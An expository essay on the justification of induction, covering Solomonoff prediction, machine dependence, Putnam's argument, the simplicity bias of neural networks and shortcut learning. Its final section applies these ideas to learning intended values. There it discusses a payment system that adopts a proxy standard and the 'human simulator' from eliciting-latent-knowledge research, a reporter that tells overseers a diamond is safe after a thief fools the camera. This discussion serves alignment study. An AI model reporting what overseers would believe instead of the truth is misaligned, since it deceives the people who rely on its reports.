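If predictor $i$ has a 100-bit code and a weight of $2^{-100}$, the regret relative to it never exceeds 69.3. A predictor that gives every bit a probability of one half loses that much in 100 predictions. Averaged over a million predictions, the regret is negligible. As with Schurz's meta-induction, the bound requires no assumption about where the data come from, but here the set of competing predictors is infinite.

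The proof doesn't depend on which predictors have the large weights. We could give a weight of one half to a predictor that expects emeralds to turn blue tomorrow, and the same three steps would still hold.

### Whether simplicity does any of the work

Advocates of Solomonoff's prior often connect it with Occam's razor. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) sets out the argument that many of their writings suggest. Solomonoff's predictors favour simple continuations of the data. They are also reliable, because if a computable, possibly random process generates the data, their predictions almost certainly converge to the true probabilities. So predictors that favour simplicity are reliable.

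Sterkenburg answers with the theorem that the Solomonoff priors obtained from all universal machines are exactly the weighted averages, with computable weights, over all "effective" sources of data. A source is effective if an algorithm can approximate its probabilities from below. The distinctive assumption of Solomonoff's predictors is thus that the source is effective. Any Bayesian average converges to the truth if the true source is among those it averages over. The argument therefore amounts to the claim that predictors which assume an effective source are reliable if the source is effective. This isn't circular in the usual way, since an effective source can be enormously complicated, but it doesn't support a preference for simplicity.

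The connection between these priors and short programs is also weaker than it seems. Suppose we feed the machine tosses of a coin that gives 1 with probability 0.9. An input of twenty ones has a probability of 0.12, while an input of five zeros has a probability of 0.00001, so a longer input can easily be more probable than a shorter one. Yet Sterkenburg notes that with suitable machines this procedure produces the same set of priors. He concludes that the priors' good properties come from giving some weight to every effective source, and that it isn't clear what Occam's razor adds.

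### Choosing the machine

Defenders usually answer worries about the choice of machine with the invariance theorem, which is the exact form of the earlier point about translators between languages. If $K_U(x)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $x$ on machine $U$, then for any two universal machines $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c$ such that, for every $x$,

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c.$$

Kelly objected that the constant can be large enough to reverse a ranking, and a machine that does this is easy to build. One such machine, $V$, starts by reading one bit of its input. If that bit is 1, $V$ prints a thousand zeros and then ones forever. If it is 0, $V$ runs $U$ on the rest of the input. Every program for $U$ also runs on $V$ with one extra bit at the front, so $V$ is universal too. If 0 stands for green and 1 for blue, "all emeralds are grue", with the change after the thousandth emerald,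 has a one-bit program on $V$.

Suppose that a string of a thousand zeros has a prior probability of $2^{-20}$ on $U$, and that most of this probability comes from programs that print zeros forever. After seeing a thousand green emeralds, someone who uses $U$ is confident that the next one will be green, while someone who uses $V$ favours blue by about a million to one.

The trick works for any finite number of predictions. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that mixing a universal prior with any computable predictor gives another universal prior. So take a computable predictor $\rho$ that disagrees with $U$ after each history on some finite list, and that gives none of those histories a probability of zero. Then form

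$$M' = (1-\varepsilon)\,\rho + \varepsilon\,M_U.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, $M'$ agrees with $\rho$ as closely as we like after every history on the list. The invariance theorem still holds, because it allows a constant of any size, and here the constant is roughly $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$.

The known guarantees depend on the choice of universal machine. On a computable sequence, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest program for that sequence. But Leike and Hutter point out that some universal machines have no programs shorter than $m$ bits, so the guarantee there allows all of the first $m$ predictions to be wrong.

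The effect can be permanent if a learner also chooses actions, because its choices determine what data it gets. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI picks the actions with the highest expected reward under a universal prior. Leike and Hutter construct a prior under which departing from a fixed policy very probably leads to zero reward forever. As long as the policy's expected reward is high enough, AIXI never departs from it. It therefore never gets evidence about what a departure would bring, and the probability it assigns to this belief never changes.

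### Putnam's argument

Nobody can run Solomonoff's predictor. Some programs compute forever without printing another bit, and no algorithm can identify all of them, so no algorithm can calculate the prior exactly or to a known precision.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam proved in 1963 that no ingenuity will get round this. He was criticizing Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction, and he showed that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. Consider again the statistician with a coin of unknown bias and an even prior over $p$. After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, she gives heads a probability of

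$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

An opponent who knows this formula always produces the outcome that the statistician finds less likely, and produces tails when she finds both equally likely. The result is tails, heads, tails, heads, and so on forever. The pattern is easy to spot, but the statistician never gives the outcome that comes next a probability above one half.

The same opponent can defeat any computable predictor by running it and doing the opposite of what it predicts. The resulting sequence is computable, so some other computable predictor gets it completely right, and the first predictor's regret relative to that one grows without limit.

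Solomonoff's predictor escapes this only because it isn't computable. We can approximate the prior from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer. But a prediction is a ratio of two such values, so successive approximations may get worse before they get better. Sterkenburg asks how anyone would use these approximations, since the user has to stop at some point and act on the current one. The user can only follow a computable stopping rule, but such a rule makes the whole method computable, so Putnam's opponent can defeat it.

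### Neth's dilemma

Neth considers how defenders of Solomonoff's prior answer the two main complaints about it. The first complaint is that the prior depends on the choice of machine. Defenders reply that the effect of this choice disappears as data accumulate, because every Solomonoff prior gives some probability to every computable sequence and the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins applies. The second complaint is that nobody can compute the prior, and defenders reply that we can approximate it, for instance by limiting how long each program may run.

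Neth shows that these answers don't fit together. Putnam's argument implies that every computable approximation assigns probability zero to some computable sequence. A different approximation may assign that sequence a positive probability. The two then disagree about which events have probability zero, so the theorem no longer applies. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart have proved that in such cases some prior assigns positive probability to the two ending up in total disagreement as the shared data grow. The difference between an ordinary machine and one like $V$, which Neth calls "gruesome", might therefore last forever.

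Requiring all acceptable approximations to rule out the same sequences would add a substantive assumption about the world, when the universal prior was supposed to assume nothing beyond computability. Another possible response is that the approximations are only tools for reporting one's real degrees of belief, which are Solomonoff's. Neth doubts that a person or a machine could have such beliefs, since any physical reasoner plausibly acts on a computable prior.

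Sterkenburg adds that the ideal gives no direction even to people who only want to approximate it. Every computable method counts as an approximation to some Solomonoff predictor, because we can design a universal machine on which only that method runs within the time limit. The only advice left is to include as many hypotheses as possible, and he asks, "did we need all this math for that?" He recommends thinking hard about which inductive bias a particular method has or should have. That seems right, but it leaves open whether a given kind of learner, such as a neural network, has a useful bias towards short programs.

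### Accessibility instead of simplicity

Ebtekar and colleagues accept most of these criticisms but still think Solomonoff's approach is the best available answer to the no-free-lunch theorems. They replace the absolute notion of simplicity with accessibility, which is how briefly one can specify something given everything one already has. *Hamlet* is long, but someone with an internet connection can fetch it with a one-line command, and someone who knows the play by heart needs only the title.

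They call the totality of information in someone's possession an information vantage point. Formally, it is a universal machine $U$ with an additional tape $q$, the oracle, that any program can consult. The tape might hold a copy of the whole internet. The new prior is the probability that a random program with access to $q$ produces an output beginning with $x$:

$$M^q(x) = P\,[\,U^q(\text{random bits}) \text{ begins with } x\,].$$

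A predictor with a million lines of code can have a large weight under this prior if a short command can download it.

To state the theorem we need a measure of how much a rival knows in advance. Let $p$ be the rival's code, $\mu_p$ its predictions, and $M^{p,q}$ the prior with access to both $p$ and $q$. The mutual information

$$MI^q(p:x) = \log_2 \frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)}$$

is the number of bits of loss that $p$ would save someone who already has $q$ and wants to predict $x$. With all losses in bits, the theorem is that for every $p$, $q$ and $x$,

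$$L(M^q,x) - L(\mu_p,x) \;\le\; MI^q(p:x) - MI^p(q:x) + c \;\le\; MI^q(p:x) + c',$$

where $c$ and $c'$ depend only on $U$. In words, a rival can beat the predictor at $q$ only to the extent that its code contains information about the data that $q$ lacks, give or take a constant. The subtracted term is the information about the data that $q$ contains and the rival lacks.

This holds because a universal machine with access to $p$ can use one fixed program to imitate the rival, so $M^p(x)$ is at least a fixed fraction of $\mu_p(x)$. The regret is therefore at most $\log_2\,(M^p(x)/M^q(x))$ plus a constant, and the logarithm equals the difference between the two mutual informations.

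For example, a rival program might contain the results of next year's 500 closest football matches. If each result is worth one bit, that program can beat $M^q$ by about 500 bits. A rival that contains a billion random digits unrelated to the matches gains practically nothing from them, although older bounds based on the length of the rival's code allowed for an enormous advantage.

A companion theorem shows that if a program of $r$ bits generates the rival from $q$ and some random numbers, the rival's expected information about $x$ is at most $r$ bits plus a constant. So people who work only with what they already have and add little new code can't expect to build anything much better than $M^q$. Ebtekar and colleagues apply this to human designers by assuming that all physical processes, including those in brains, are computable.

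These guarantees apply only to log loss and, like Schurz's, fail if every prediction has to be a plain yes or no. Since $M^q$ isn't computable, Ebtekar and colleagues offer it as a standard for learners with unlimited computing power, not as a practical method.

### Does the vantage point escape the circle?

Ebtekar and colleagues deliberately avoid assuming in the theorem that the world is simple. They also prove a more conventional result, that if a computable process generates the data, the expected regret of $M^q$ against every possible rival is at most the complexity of that process relative to $q$, plus a constant. They consider this result weak because nothing about our position guarantees that the process is simple relative to that position. Our position does, however, limit which rivals we could have built. The main theorem therefore gives a means-ends justification to people who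 want to avoid being outpredicted by methods within their reach.

But the guarantee holds for every vantage point, including perverse ones. Ebtekar and colleagues note that a machine with a finite oracle is just another universal machine, so we can treat the emerald machine $V$ as a vantage point. Since $M_V(x)$ is always at least half of $M_U(x)$, the total loss with $V$ never exceeds the total loss with $U$ by more than one bit, on any data whatever. Yet after a thousand green emeralds, $V$ leads to a nearly certain prediction of blue. These are the losses if the next emerald is green after all:

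| Machine | Loss on the first 1,000 emeralds | Loss on the next one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $U$ | 20 bits | almost 0 | about 20 bits |
| $V$ | 1 bit | 20 bits | 21 bits |

With $V$, the learner first gains 19 bits, because the grue hypothesis has a large weight and correctly predicts a thousand green emeralds. It then loses 20 bits at once. A bound on the running total allows this loss, so the bound is little help to someone who has to act on the next prediction.

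Ebtekar and colleagues would answer that we don't choose our vantage point in this way. It consists of the libraries, languages and data that we have, in which "green" is easy to find and "grue" is not. They suggest that the underlying machine $U$ be one that people could all agree on, with short translators for every computer in common use. This is better than picking a machine at will, but it is close to Goodman's appeal to past use, and like that appeal it gives no reason to expect that emeralds examined in the future will be green. Ebtekar and colleagues admit that they can't be sure $M^q$ will predict accurately, only that no realistic alternative is substantially better.

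People with the same information can still choose to use it differently. Suppose a learner has already seen a thousand green emeralds. If it treats them as the beginning of the sequence it is predicting, the probability it gives to blue tends to zero as the number of green emeralds grows. If it puts them on the oracle tape and starts a new sequence, that probability never falls below some fixed positive value, however many green emeralds are on the tape. The theorem holds for both learners but compares them with different predictors. The learner that continues the sequence has to do well against "always green" on the whole sequence, while the one that starts a new sequence also has to do well against predictors that begin with blue. Ebtekar and colleagues recommend continuing the sequence to keep the total loss low, and starting a new one to get a separate guarantee for each new sequence.

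## The built-in simplicity bias of neural networks

Engineers who train a neural network choose an architecture, which sets how many simple computing units the network has and how they connect. A program then adjusts the connection weights until the outputs fit the training data. The engineers rarely choose a prior or order hypothesis classes, yet large networks trained this way do well on new cases, so they must have an inductive bias that suits their data. Many researchers think this bias is a preference for simple functions that nobody built in on purpose.

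### Networks that can fit anything

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained several standard networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training photographs in ten categories such as cats and trucks. They then replaced all the labels with random ones and trained the same networks again. These are the results without any explicit penalty on complexity:

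| Network | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (1.6 million weights) | true | 100% | 85.8% |
| | random | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet (1.4 million weights) | true | 100% | 76.1% |
| | random | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three fully connected layers (1.7 million weights) | true | 100% | 52.4% |
| | random | 100% | 10.5% |

On ImageNet, with 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger network learned 95% of the random labels.

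Low effective capacity can't explain the good results on true labels, because the networks also fit the random labels with hardly any mistakes on the training set. If training could reach only a small part of what a network can express, its effective capacity would be low. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the capacity theorems would then guarantee a small generalization gap, and the networks would have made many training mistakes on the random labels.

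Zhang and colleagues also switched the usual regularizers on and off, including weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. The small Inception network scored 89.1% with both and 85.8% with neither. On ImageNet, removing all regularizers lowered accuracy much more, from 77.8% to 59.8%, but guessing would score 0.1%. A network trained with weight decay and another common regularizer still fit 91% of the random ImageNet labels. So explicit regularization helps, but most of the accuracy doesn't depend on it.

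### Fitting noise without much harm

Fitting the training data perfectly, noise included, is called interpolation. Suppose mangoes are good when their softness is above 0.45, but the shopper writes down the wrong verdict one time in ten, at random. Even the best possible rule $h^*$ then disagrees with a tenth of future records. Call this noise level $q$. A hypothesis $\hat h$ that interpolates has an empirical error of zero, so its generalization gap is

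$$L_D(\hat h) - L_S(\hat h) = L_D(\hat h) \;\ge\; L_D(h^*) = q.$$

No correct bound on the gap can be lower than 10% here, even with a billion mangoes. The margins in the capacity theorems shrink towards zero as the sample grows, so they can't cover a learner that interpolates noisy data. Any guarantee whose margin vanishes for every distribution is vacuous for such a learner. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that all bounds for it are vacuous, which is a little too strong, since with 1% noise a bound of 2% would still be useful.

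Interpolation can still be harmless. The rule "good above 0.45, except at the exact softness of each mango with a wrong record, where the rule repeats the record" fits every record. A new mango will practically never have exactly the same softness as an exception, so the rule is wrong on about 10% of new records, and no rule can do better. Peter Bartlett and colleagues found something similar in certain linear models, where the learned function is the sum of a simple part that predicts well and a spiky part that fits the noise.

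Real networks do this less well. When Zhang and colleagues randomized a growing share of the CIFAR-10 training labels, the networks still fit every label, but test error rose steadily to 90%, the rate expected from guessing.

In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a related pattern called double descent. As the hypothesis class grows, test error first falls and then rises, as classical theory predicts. It peaks around where the class is just large enough to fit the training data exactly. If the class keeps growing, test error falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

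Belkin's explanation is that a larger class of hypotheses offers more choice. When a class is barely large enough, it may contain only one hypothesis that fits all the data, and that one may be very jagged. A larger class contains this hypothesis and many others that fit, so the smoothest is at least as smooth as before. Alicia Curth and colleagues object that for several methods the second descent disappears when capacity is measured by the effective number of parameters, though they don't discuss deep networks. Belkin's explanation also works only if the learner picks smooth hypotheses and smooth hypotheses predict better.

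### How gradient descent breaks ties

For linear models, we can prove which of the hypotheses that fit the data a learner picks. Suppose a model predicts a mango's rating as $w_1 \times \text{softness} + w_2 \times \text{redness}$, and the only training case has softness 1, redness 1 and a rating of 1. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit this case. We start both weights at zero and train with gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Since the two inputs are equal, both weights grow at the same rate and stop at one half.

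In Zhang and colleagues' general argument, every training step adds a multiple of some training input to the weights, so the final weights are a combination of the training inputs. Only one such combination fits the data exactly, and it is also the solution with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Belkin recommends choosing the smoothest function among those that fit perfectly, and calls this "a very pure form of Occam's razor". Unlike structural risk minimization, this approach doesn't sacrifice fit for simplicity.

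But the norm depends on the units. If the shopper scores redness from 0 to 10 instead, the same mango has the inputs 1 and 10. The weight on redness now grows ten times as fast as the weight on softness, so training ends with a weight of 10/101 on redness and 1/101 on softness. For a new mango with softness 1 and no redness, the first model predicts a rating of 0.5 and the second predicts about 0.01. Each model has the smallest norm in its own units, and the training data don't determine which units are right.

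Zhang and colleagues found the same difficulty with handwritten digits. The smallest-norm solution on raw pixels had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After they transformed the images with a standard filter, the norm rose to 390 and the error halved. They concluded that a small norm explains only a very small part of why a model generalizes.

### Simple functions fill more of the parameter space

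Another mechanism doesn't depend on gradient descent. If we set a network's weights at random, some functions may turn up far more often than others, because many more weight settings produce them. These frequencies form a prior over functions that comes with the architecture.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured this prior for functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return yes or no. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function can be written as a string of 128 bits, and there are $2^{128}$ functions, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$. They drew the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded the function each draw produced. They estimated each function's complexity $K$ with a compression algorithm, because Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed.

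When the random weights had a small spread, a function's probability fell roughly as $2^{-K}$. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows as $2^K$, so the two effects cancel, and the network was about as likely to produce a simple function as a complex one. This is a very strong bias, because nearly all functions are complex. Even a slightly weaker bias would leave complex functions more likely overall. If probabilities fell only as $2^{-0.9K}$, the functions of complexity 100 would together be 32 times as probable as those of complexity 50.

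Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by drawing the weights with eight times the spread. The simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function, but this no longer offset the much larger number of complex ones. They trained the strongly and weakly biased networks until each fit 64 of the inputs perfectly, then tested them on the other 64. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit the training half, and picking one at random gives chance performance on the test half. The strongly biased network did much better than the weakly biased one when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

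They also tried rejecting every function above a chosen level of complexity. An unbiased learner made more errors as they raised the limit. The strongly biased network's error hardly changed once the limit had passed the complexity of the target, so its built-in bias served the same purpose as a small hypothesis class in the classical theory.

This is better evidence than most because the researchers varied the bias itself. Larger starting weights could also affect training in other ways, but a Bayesian calculation using only the prior and the data predicted fairly well how complex the trained networks' functions would be. With handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, a larger spread of starting weights again made test results worse. Those systems are too big for the full calculation, so the argument there relies on the similarity to the small case.

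Some researchers use the term "volume hypothesis" for the idea that functions which generalize well occupy a large volume of parameter space. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) treats this as a consequence of the simplicity bias and connects it with the bounds that use a prior. Suppose one in a million random settings of the weights produces the target function. If we use that fraction as the function's prior probability, the Occam bound gives a margin of about 0.09 for 1,000 training cases, however many weights the network has.

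*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) looked for the same bias in larger systems. GPT-3, an early large language model, gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas, and this effect was stronger in larger versions. GPT-3 could have learned this from its training text, but GPT-2 models with random weights, which had seen no text, also favoured simple ten-symbol sequences, such as one symbol repeated.

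In another experiment, Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as flight delays, turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and gave the images to networks designed for photographs. The networks did well, and error bounds based on their compressed size came close to their actual error. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that real data from very different fields tend towards low complexity, and that neural networks do too. They credit the architecture more than the training method, since networks trained in quite different ways also generalize well.

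### Does the name do the work of a proof?

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that none of this required a new theory. He reproduces the pattern with a polynomial of degree 150 and a penalty that grows with the degree of each term. The polynomial stays close to a simple curve when the data follow one, but it can also fit pure noise. In a further test on three problems, a penalized polynomial of degree 15 did at least as well as an ordinary polynomial of degree 2 or 15 at every sample size. Wilson's general approach is to combine a very flexible hypothesis class with a soft preference for simple members, and he thinks the Occam and PAC-Bayes bounds explain why this works.

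Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this explanation does not connect simplicity to good generalization. Researchers use "simplicity" to mean a property of single functions, such as a small norm or a short description. A theorem links the capacity of a class of functions to good generalization, but no theorem does this for these properties, even though the name suggests that one does.

They argue that Wilson's bounds don't supply the missing theorem, because such a bound is tight only if the functions that fit the data happen to have short codes under the chosen prior.

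The bounds explain part of what puzzled Zhang and colleagues, because a network that fits true labels can have a short code, while one that fits random labels almost certainly can't. Wilson seems right that the old theory is enough on this point. But the bounds don't explain why a function that is short in a network's own code should fit photographs of cats. Ebtekar and colleagues add that a universal class with a soft preference avoids the underfitting that small classes risk, but prevents overfitting only if the preference suits the problem. Apparently no method provably prevents both underfitting and overfitting.

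### Three attempts to supply the missing step

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three ways to explain why the bias suits the data, without endorsing any of them.

The most direct answer to why a simplicity bias works is that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen proposes that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature, and that we should accept this as a basic principle of induction because we have to start somewhere. This is openly circular as a justification. It could still serve as an explanation, but that would take evidence that the world is simple in the relevant sense, and much of the available evidence is the success of neural networks. Mingard and colleagues, for instance, suggest that this success must reveal something deep about nature. They may be right, but if the success is our evidence that nature is simple, we can't also use nature's simplicity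 to explain the success.

People may instead make the data simple by the way they collect them. For CIFAR-10, people chose the photographs and settled on ten categories that are easy to tell apart. They need not have put in particular patterns by hand, as long as the process tends to leave patterns that a network can find. This explanation is more modest and easier to investigate, though Sterkenburg and colleagues admit that it fits text from the internet less well, since developers take in whatever people have written. And if the simplicity comes from how people chose the training cases, there is less reason to expect it in cases that nobody chose.

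The remaining option is to explain the success field by field. Robert Batterman and James Woodward argue that real-world photographs have statistical regularities, including correlations among many pixels at once, that deep networks are good at exploiting. This option seems the most promising of the three, and it resembles Norton's view that appeals to simplicity stand in for facts about the subject. But Sterkenburg and colleagues call it a retreat because it gives up the hope of a general principle. They also doubt whether these regularities amount to simplicity.

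### Where the bias doesn't fit

*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence for the local view. Every unit in a network passes its input through a fixed curve, the activation function. The usual choice, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Earlier work had traced much of the simplicity bias to ReLU. Teney and colleagues used a program to redesign the curve for each dataset by repeatedly training a network, checking it on held-out data and adjusting the curve.

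For classifying images, the new activation functions hardly improved on ReLU, and one of them resembled a smoothed ReLU that engineers already use. The researchers then trained networks to output the category's number as a quantity instead of choosing among ten options. ReLU networks did much worse at this, and the new activation functions clearly helped by producing more complex functions. Both tasks used the same images and categories, so whether the bias suits a problem can't depend only on how simple the world is.

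On 16 tabular datasets, ordinary networks mostly did worse than decision trees, which classify cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. New activation functions closed the gap, although the best level of complexity varied by dataset. On 22 arithmetic tasks, such as addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock, a single new activation function raised average accuracy from 19.9% to 61.5%.

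Teney and colleagues used small networks and accept that the simplicity bias works well on average. Their program also needed held-out data from each task, so the experiments show that better biases exist but don't show that anyone could have picked them in advance.

This matters most in their experiment on shortcuts. They made collages of a handwritten digit and a photograph, and in the training set both parts indicated the right label. ReLU networks relied on the digit alone. When only the photograph was informative, the networks scored 10%, the same as guessing. A different activation function made networks rely more on the photograph, though with enough training they returned to relying on the digit. Finding that function required validation images in which only the photograph indicated the label, so someone already had to know which part mattered.

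### When networks prefer the wrong feature

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, try to predict when a network will take such a shortcut. They treat it as a compressor that wants the lowest total cost

$$L(p) + N\,d(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe a predictor $p$, $N$ is the number of training cases, and $d(p)$ is the number of bits that $p$ wastes on each case by predicting imperfectly. A simple predictor has a low fixed cost and a complex but more accurate one has a low cost per case. The compressor switches from the simple one to the complex one at

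$$N^* = \frac{L(\text{complex}) - L(\text{simple})}{d(\text{simple}) - d(\text{complex})}.$$

In their main test, a network has to say whether a handwritten digit is at least 5. The shape of the digit always gives the right answer, but the digits are also red or green, and the colour matches the answer in 75% of the training cases. Colour is easier to learn. Suppose that the rule for shapes takes 10,000 more bits to describe than the rule for colours. Then the formula gives these switching points:

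| Training cases in which colour matches the answer | Cases needed before shape wins |
|---|---|
| 75% | about 12,300 |
| 95% | about 34,900 |
| 99% | about 123,800 |
| 100% | shape never wins |

The networks behaved much as predicted, relying on colour when they had few training cases and on shape when they had many. Across many variants of the task, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. However, the theory predicts a sudden switch, and the networks switched gradually.

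The experiments used small networks and artificial images. The researchers also measured description length by how quickly the same kind of network learns a feature, so "simple" means little more than "quick for this network to learn". The result is still useful because it links how fast a network learns each feature separately to which one it will rely on when both are present.

In another version of the task, the simplicity bias helped. The shape now gave the right answer only 85% of the time. Each image also carried one of 100 watermarks, and a network that memorized them all could combine watermark and colour to get every training label right. This method fails when the watermarks change. With a moderate number of training cases, the networks relied on shape because the watermarks were too hard to learn. With more cases, they switched to the watermarks, so more data made them less reliable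 here.

*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends the opposite bias for hard problems. If a problem has puzzled engineers for decades, a trivial solution probably doesn't exist, so a learner should distrust any simple rule that seems to solve it. That advice would have steered the networks away from colour in the first version of the task, but towards the watermarks in the second.

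## What the guarantees say about learning intended values

The researchers who trained networks on coloured digits knew that shape was the right feature, and they could count how often a network used it. Developers who train an AI system on judged examples of good conduct also want it to follow the intended standard rather than a proxy that fits the same examples. Their task is harder because the situations that matter most may be ones they have never seen or can't judge.

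### A system that pays invoices

Suppose a company trains an AI system to pay its suppliers. Staff mark several thousand past invoices "pay" or "don't pay", and the system learns from their judgements. The intended standard is to pay for goods that have arrived. A proxy that fits most of the same examples is to pay whenever there is a signed delivery note.

The two standards differ on invoices with forged notes. Suppose 1% of all invoices have one, and the judges always check the warehouse in person. The probability that $n$ independent training invoices include no forged note is $0.99^n$, which falls below 5% at $n = 299$. So about 300 invoices give a 95% chance of including at least one forged note, and a single such case, correctly judged, is enough to show that the proxy is wrong. If only one invoice in 10,000 has a forged note, the same chance requires about 30,000 invoices.

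A learner may still keep the proxy after seeing such a case, because it can treat the case as noise. If the figures for shape and colour also held for invoices, the learner would keep a proxy that is right 99% of the time until it had seen more than a thousand forged notes.

Suppose the training invoices come from a period when nobody forged notes. The two standards then give the same answer in every training case, so they have the same empirical error on every sample. Under the i.i.d. assumption, they also have the same true risk. Any bound on the risk of one is therefore a bound on the risk of the other, and a million more invoices from the same period would not distinguish them.

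Econometricians call this an identification problem, meaning one that doesn't shrink as the sample grows. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, give the example of surveys that many people don't answer. Surveying more people at the same response rate reveals nothing about those who don't respond. The researcher needs either a different kind of data, such as tax records, or an assumption about the nonrespondents. Similarly, the company could add forged notes to the training set, but only if somebody has thought of them.

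The third possibility is that the judges check only the paperwork. Forged notes again make up 1% of the training set, but the judges mark those invoices "pay" because the paperwork looks fine. Measured against their labels, the proxy makes no errors and the intended standard is wrong 1% of the time. The true risk is also measured against labels of this kind, so more data and better guarantees only make it more certain that the learner picks the proxy.

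The proxy fits the labels better than the intended standard does if the judges err in more than half of the cases where the standards differ. If they err in a share $e$ of those cases, the intended standard disagrees with $0.01e$ of the labels and the proxy with $0.01(1-e)$. Judges who err in 60% of those cases are still right about 99.4% of all invoices.

### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a problem in AI alignment that has the same structure. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show if it carries out a given plan, and people approve plans whose predicted video looks good. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it. To predict that video, the system must have worked out that the picture would be false.

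The obvious remedy is to train a reporter, an extra part of the network that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, so the developers train the reporter on those situations and hope that it also answers honestly in others. Christiano and colleagues compare two reporters that this training might produce. The direct translator finds the answer in the system's internal representation of the situation and puts it into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

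The two reporters give identical answers in situations that people understand, so the training data can't distinguish them. If the labelers ever make a mistake, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces the mistake. When a thief fools the camera, the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

A simplicity preference seems to favour the direct translator, which reports honestly, over the human simulator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world, while the translator only has to locate each human concept in the system's own model.

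Christiano and colleagues answer that this depends on the size of the system's model. The human simulator's description length depends only on people, so it stays the same as the system becomes more sophisticated, while the direct translator's grows with no obvious upper limit. For example, if the system represents the room as a vast number of atoms, the translator needs to specify which arrangements count as a diamond. Suppose the simulator takes 10 million bits, and the translator takes 1 million for a small system and 50 million for a very large one. A preference for short descriptions then selects the honest translator for the small system and the dishonest simulator for the large one.

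They are more hopeful about a penalty on computation time. The human simulator has to reason through the evidence as a person would, while the direct translator can reuse reasoning that the system has already done. This advantage could grow with the size of the system, but it disappears if the training questions are so easy that imitating a person's reasoning takes very little computation.

The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions in the two months after publishing the problem and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* sorts them into families and gives a counterexample to each. One proposal was to penalize reporters whose answers jump when the situation has hardly changed. In a series of ten thefts, for example, the thief might put a screen in front of the camera faster each time, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames. The direct translator reports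 all ten thefts, while the human simulator reports the first nine and then suddenly reports that the diamond is safe.

It is difficult to define a small change. The natural measure is how much the numbers inside the network change, but a system might store its knowledge as something like sentences, and inserting the word "not" into a sentence barely alters the text while greatly changing the world it describes. Smoothness depends on the choice of scale here, as it did for the mangoes.

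These counterexamples show how a method could fail but don't estimate how often it would. Christiano and colleagues regard many approaches as still open, but they also suspect that for any set of consistency checks, some dishonest reporter would pass them all. If so, whether training produces an honest reporter again depends on inductive bias.

### What each account would need

None of the earlier theorems is about values, so applying them to the invoices takes some inference. The guarantees based on capacity and on PAC-Bayes bounds limit the probability of a mistake on the next case. To apply them to the company, we would also have to assume that invoices in use come from the same distribution as those in training, and that the judges apply the intended standard. A better hypothesis class or a shorter code can tighten the bounds but can't replace either assumption.

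The other group does not need the i.i.d. assumption. Suppose the system predicts with a weighted average of hypotheses, as Solomonoff's predictor does, and the intended standard has a weight of $2^{-k}$. If the judgements are correct, the intended standard has no loss, so the regret bound limits the system's total log loss to $k$ bits. The system loses at least one bit whenever it gives the correct answer a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most $k$ times, however the invoices change and whatever the suppliers try. If the weight is $2^{-1000}$, it can happen at most a thousand times over the company's whole future.

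This guarantee holds under exactly the kind of change that invalidates the other guarantees. But it works only if someone correctly judges each case afterwards and the system learns from the judgement. It also doesn't limit how much harm a mistake can do, and one of the thousand mistakes could be a payment that bankrupts the company.

Kelly's account also requires that a forged note eventually be discovered and that the company survive until then. It counts a retraction once, whether the retraction corrects a £50 payment or a £50 million one. But Kelly's theory does contain some sensible advice here. As with the two kinds of particle rattling in the machine, the next informative case could refute either standard, so the razor requires waiting. For a system that has to act, waiting would presumably mean asking a member of staff whenever the standards disagree.

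A Bayesian learner needs a prior that already favours the intended standard. If both standards predict every judgement equally well, then

$$\frac{P(\text{intended} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{proxy} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{intended})}{P(\text{proxy})}.$$

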